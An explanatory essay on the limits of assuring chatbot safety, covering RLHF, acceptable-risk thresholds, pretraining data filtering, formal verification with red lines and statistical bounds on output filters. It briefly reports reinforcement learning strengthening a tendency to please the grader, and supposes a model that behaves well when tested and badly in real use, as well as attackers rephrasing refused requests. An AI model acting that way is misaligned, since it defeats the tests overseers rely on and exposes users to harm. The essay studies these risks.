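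This is fairly direct evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a tendency to please the grader. But the run included no safety training, and OpenAI has since replaced o3, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the tendency is in finished chatbots. It also doesn't show that the models were hiding anything.

In 2022, Astral Codex Ten warned of a more serious possibility, that a capable model might behave well while watched and badly afterwards. If a model could tell a test from a real conversation, it could pass any number of tests and still give users harmful advice. Passing would then be weak evidence that the model is safe in real use.

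### Acceptable risk in other fields

Supporters of safety tuning can reply that reactors, aircraft and medicines don't have failure rates of zero either. Russell mostly accepts this. According to Koch, he said in Munich that people accept nuclear power at a meltdown risk of one in a million per year because they can see the benefits and engineers can quantify the safeguards. He wants AI developers to show, before releasing a system, that the risk of losing control of it is below a defined threshold.

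It is less clear how low that threshold should be. Russell suggested in Munich that people might accept a one-in-100-million risk of human extinction, but he told Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable level would presumably be zero. Neither figure is a sensible target for less serious harms, such as a bad answer about a rash.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about evidence. Russell (2023) argues in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* that developers should have to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators, as is required for nuclear power, aviation and medicines. Engineers can calculate much of a reactor's risk from parts they understand, which isn't possible for a language model. The comparison with medicines supports the other side better. Regulators have approved drugs that nobody fully understood, on the basis of trials showing that they did more good than harm, and a chatbot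 could in principle pass a similar trial.

But a drug is still the same molecule after its trial, whereas companies often update their chatbots, sometimes without changing the name. Some users also look for ways to make chatbots fail, which patients don't do with drugs.

Another reply is that failure rates can fall far enough even if they never reach zero. The formula supports this for harm the reward model recognises. With β at 0.5, each extra point in the reward gap cuts the odds of a harmful answer by a factor of about seven. Real failure rates have fallen too. Transluce found almost no cases of recent models encouraging suicide. A 2022 Astral Codex Ten post said OpenAI might eventually reach the usual standard of computer security, where only an intelligence agency and a few obsessives can break in. That would be good enough for most advice. The same post warned that the approach is not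 good enough when even one failure would be disastrous, as it could be with a biological weapon.

Adding layers of protection also makes a chatbot safer, though probably by less than it does for a reactor. A reactor's layers can be physically different, such as a control rod and a concrete wall. A chatbot's layers are often language models trained on similar text, so they may miss the same harmful answers, much like reward models trained on the same comparisons.

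### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

When β is above zero and rewards are finite, the RLHF formula gives an answer a probability of exactly zero only if its probability was zero before tuning. If π₀(y|x) is zero, π(y|x) stays zero however wrong the reward model's score is. Wolf and colleagues' theorem also doesn't apply to behaviour that starts with zero probability. Developers can try to get close to this by removing dangerous material before pretraining, so that the model never learns it.

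In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated abilities, and they resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Ordinary safety tuning is much easier to undo, so filtering has an advantage for open-weight models. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, where a search tool might put it.

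Filtering training data can limit what a model recalls on its own, but not what it can do with a document it is given. The model might also work out the missing facts from harmless ones. The probability of this may be very low, but nobody can prove that it is zero, and such inference may become easier as models get better at reasoning.

The method suits biological and chemical weapons best, because the dangerous knowledge is specialised and few people need it. It offers little protection against shootings and stabbings, since a map or a shop's address is ordinary information. It would help even less with suicide, because writing a farewell note or agreeing that life is hopeless takes no special knowledge. It could do harm in medicine, where many bad answers result from a model having too little knowledge or taking too little into account.

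### Formal verification

A formal proof would be the strongest kind of assurance, because it covers every case that fits its assumptions, including cases nobody has tested. In *AI*, a talk to other safety researchers, Russell (2024) called it hopeless to take AI systems as given and then try to make them safe. He wants developers to build systems that are safe by construction, which would need no testing if built properly. He compared the current approach to an airline industry that breeds ever larger birds to carry passengers, then complains when regulators object that the birds eat the passengers.

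Proving that a system is safe requires a precise definition of "safe". Russell told Handelsblatt that this is fairly easy for an aircraft, which shouldn't touch the ground unless someone wants it to. AI systems have so many uses, and can do harm in so many ways, that "safe" is almost impossible to define for them. He therefore proposes red lines, which are specific behaviours that a developer must prove its system will never show. He describes such proofs as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

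His examples of red lines have included an AI copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers and advising terrorists on biological weapons. Suicide and medical advice aren't among them, which makes sense because whether a sentence about a medicine is harmful depends on the reader, and no definition based on the text alone can capture that. Even the line around biological weapons is clear only in extreme cases, because much of the same knowledge is part of ordinary microbiology.

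Researchers also can't prove such a property for a large language model by checking every possible message, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different messages of 100 tokens. A proof would have to cover all of them by reasoning about how the model's billions of parameters work, which nobody fully understands.

Russell would rather replace the technology. He proposes a system that only chooses the next correct step in a mathematical proof, so that it can state only true consequences of what people have told it. Such a system would be of little use to someone in despair. He also proposes a machine designed to serve people's interests and to account for its uncertainty about what those interests are. He admitted in 2024 that he and his colleagues could not yet tell people to throw away ChatGPT and buy one of these systems instead.

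Proofs are more practical for the ordinary software around a model. A company could prove that its medical app never displays a dose above the maximum in an approved table, whatever the model writes. The app could still display a dose that is within the limit but wrong for the patient. For conversations about suicide, a company could prove that a helpline number always appears once a classifier has flagged a message, but not that the classifier will flag the right messages. For questions about weapons, it could prove that every answer passes through the output filter before reaching the user, which is useful only if the filter is good at catching harmful answers.

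### Statistical bounds

Statistical guarantees don't require anyone to understand the model, so they partly answer step 4 of Russell's argument. Companies can also use them to adjust a product, as well as to measure a finished one. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that lets a company choose how strict a filter must be to meet a target failure rate.

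The company first collects n dangerous conversations and labels the answers. It then tightens the filter until

(number of harmful answers that get through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target rate

With 9,999 conversations and a target of one in 1,000, the filter may let through at most nine harmful answers. The chance that it fails on the next dangerous conversation is then at most one in 1,000, averaged over the samples the company could have drawn. With fewer than 999 conversations, the company couldn't guarantee that target even if the filter let through no harmful answers.

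A filter that blocked everything would always meet the target, so the guarantee doesn't limit how many harmless answers the filter blocks. It also holds only if the labels are right and the next conversation comes from the same source as the sample. If the company updates the model or people start using it differently, the guarantee lapses until the company repeats the work.

Medicine fits these conditions best, because the average standard is reasonable for patients' questions. The main difficulty is that a filter can't supply a missing question or a better diagnosis, so the company would also need to measure how often the chatbot's advice is wrong.

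A bound can limit how often a chatbot gives harmful content across all conversations with users at risk of suicide, if the company can collect and label enough real conversations. But the bound applies to the average, so a chatbot could meet the target and still fail nearly every time with a small group of users, such as people who joke about their plans or write in a private code.

For weapons, the guarantee fails in the most important case, when an attacker who gets a refusal changes the message. The new message no longer comes from the same source as the sample. A company can add each newly discovered technique to the sample and recalibrate the filter, but the bound still covers only the techniques the company knows about.
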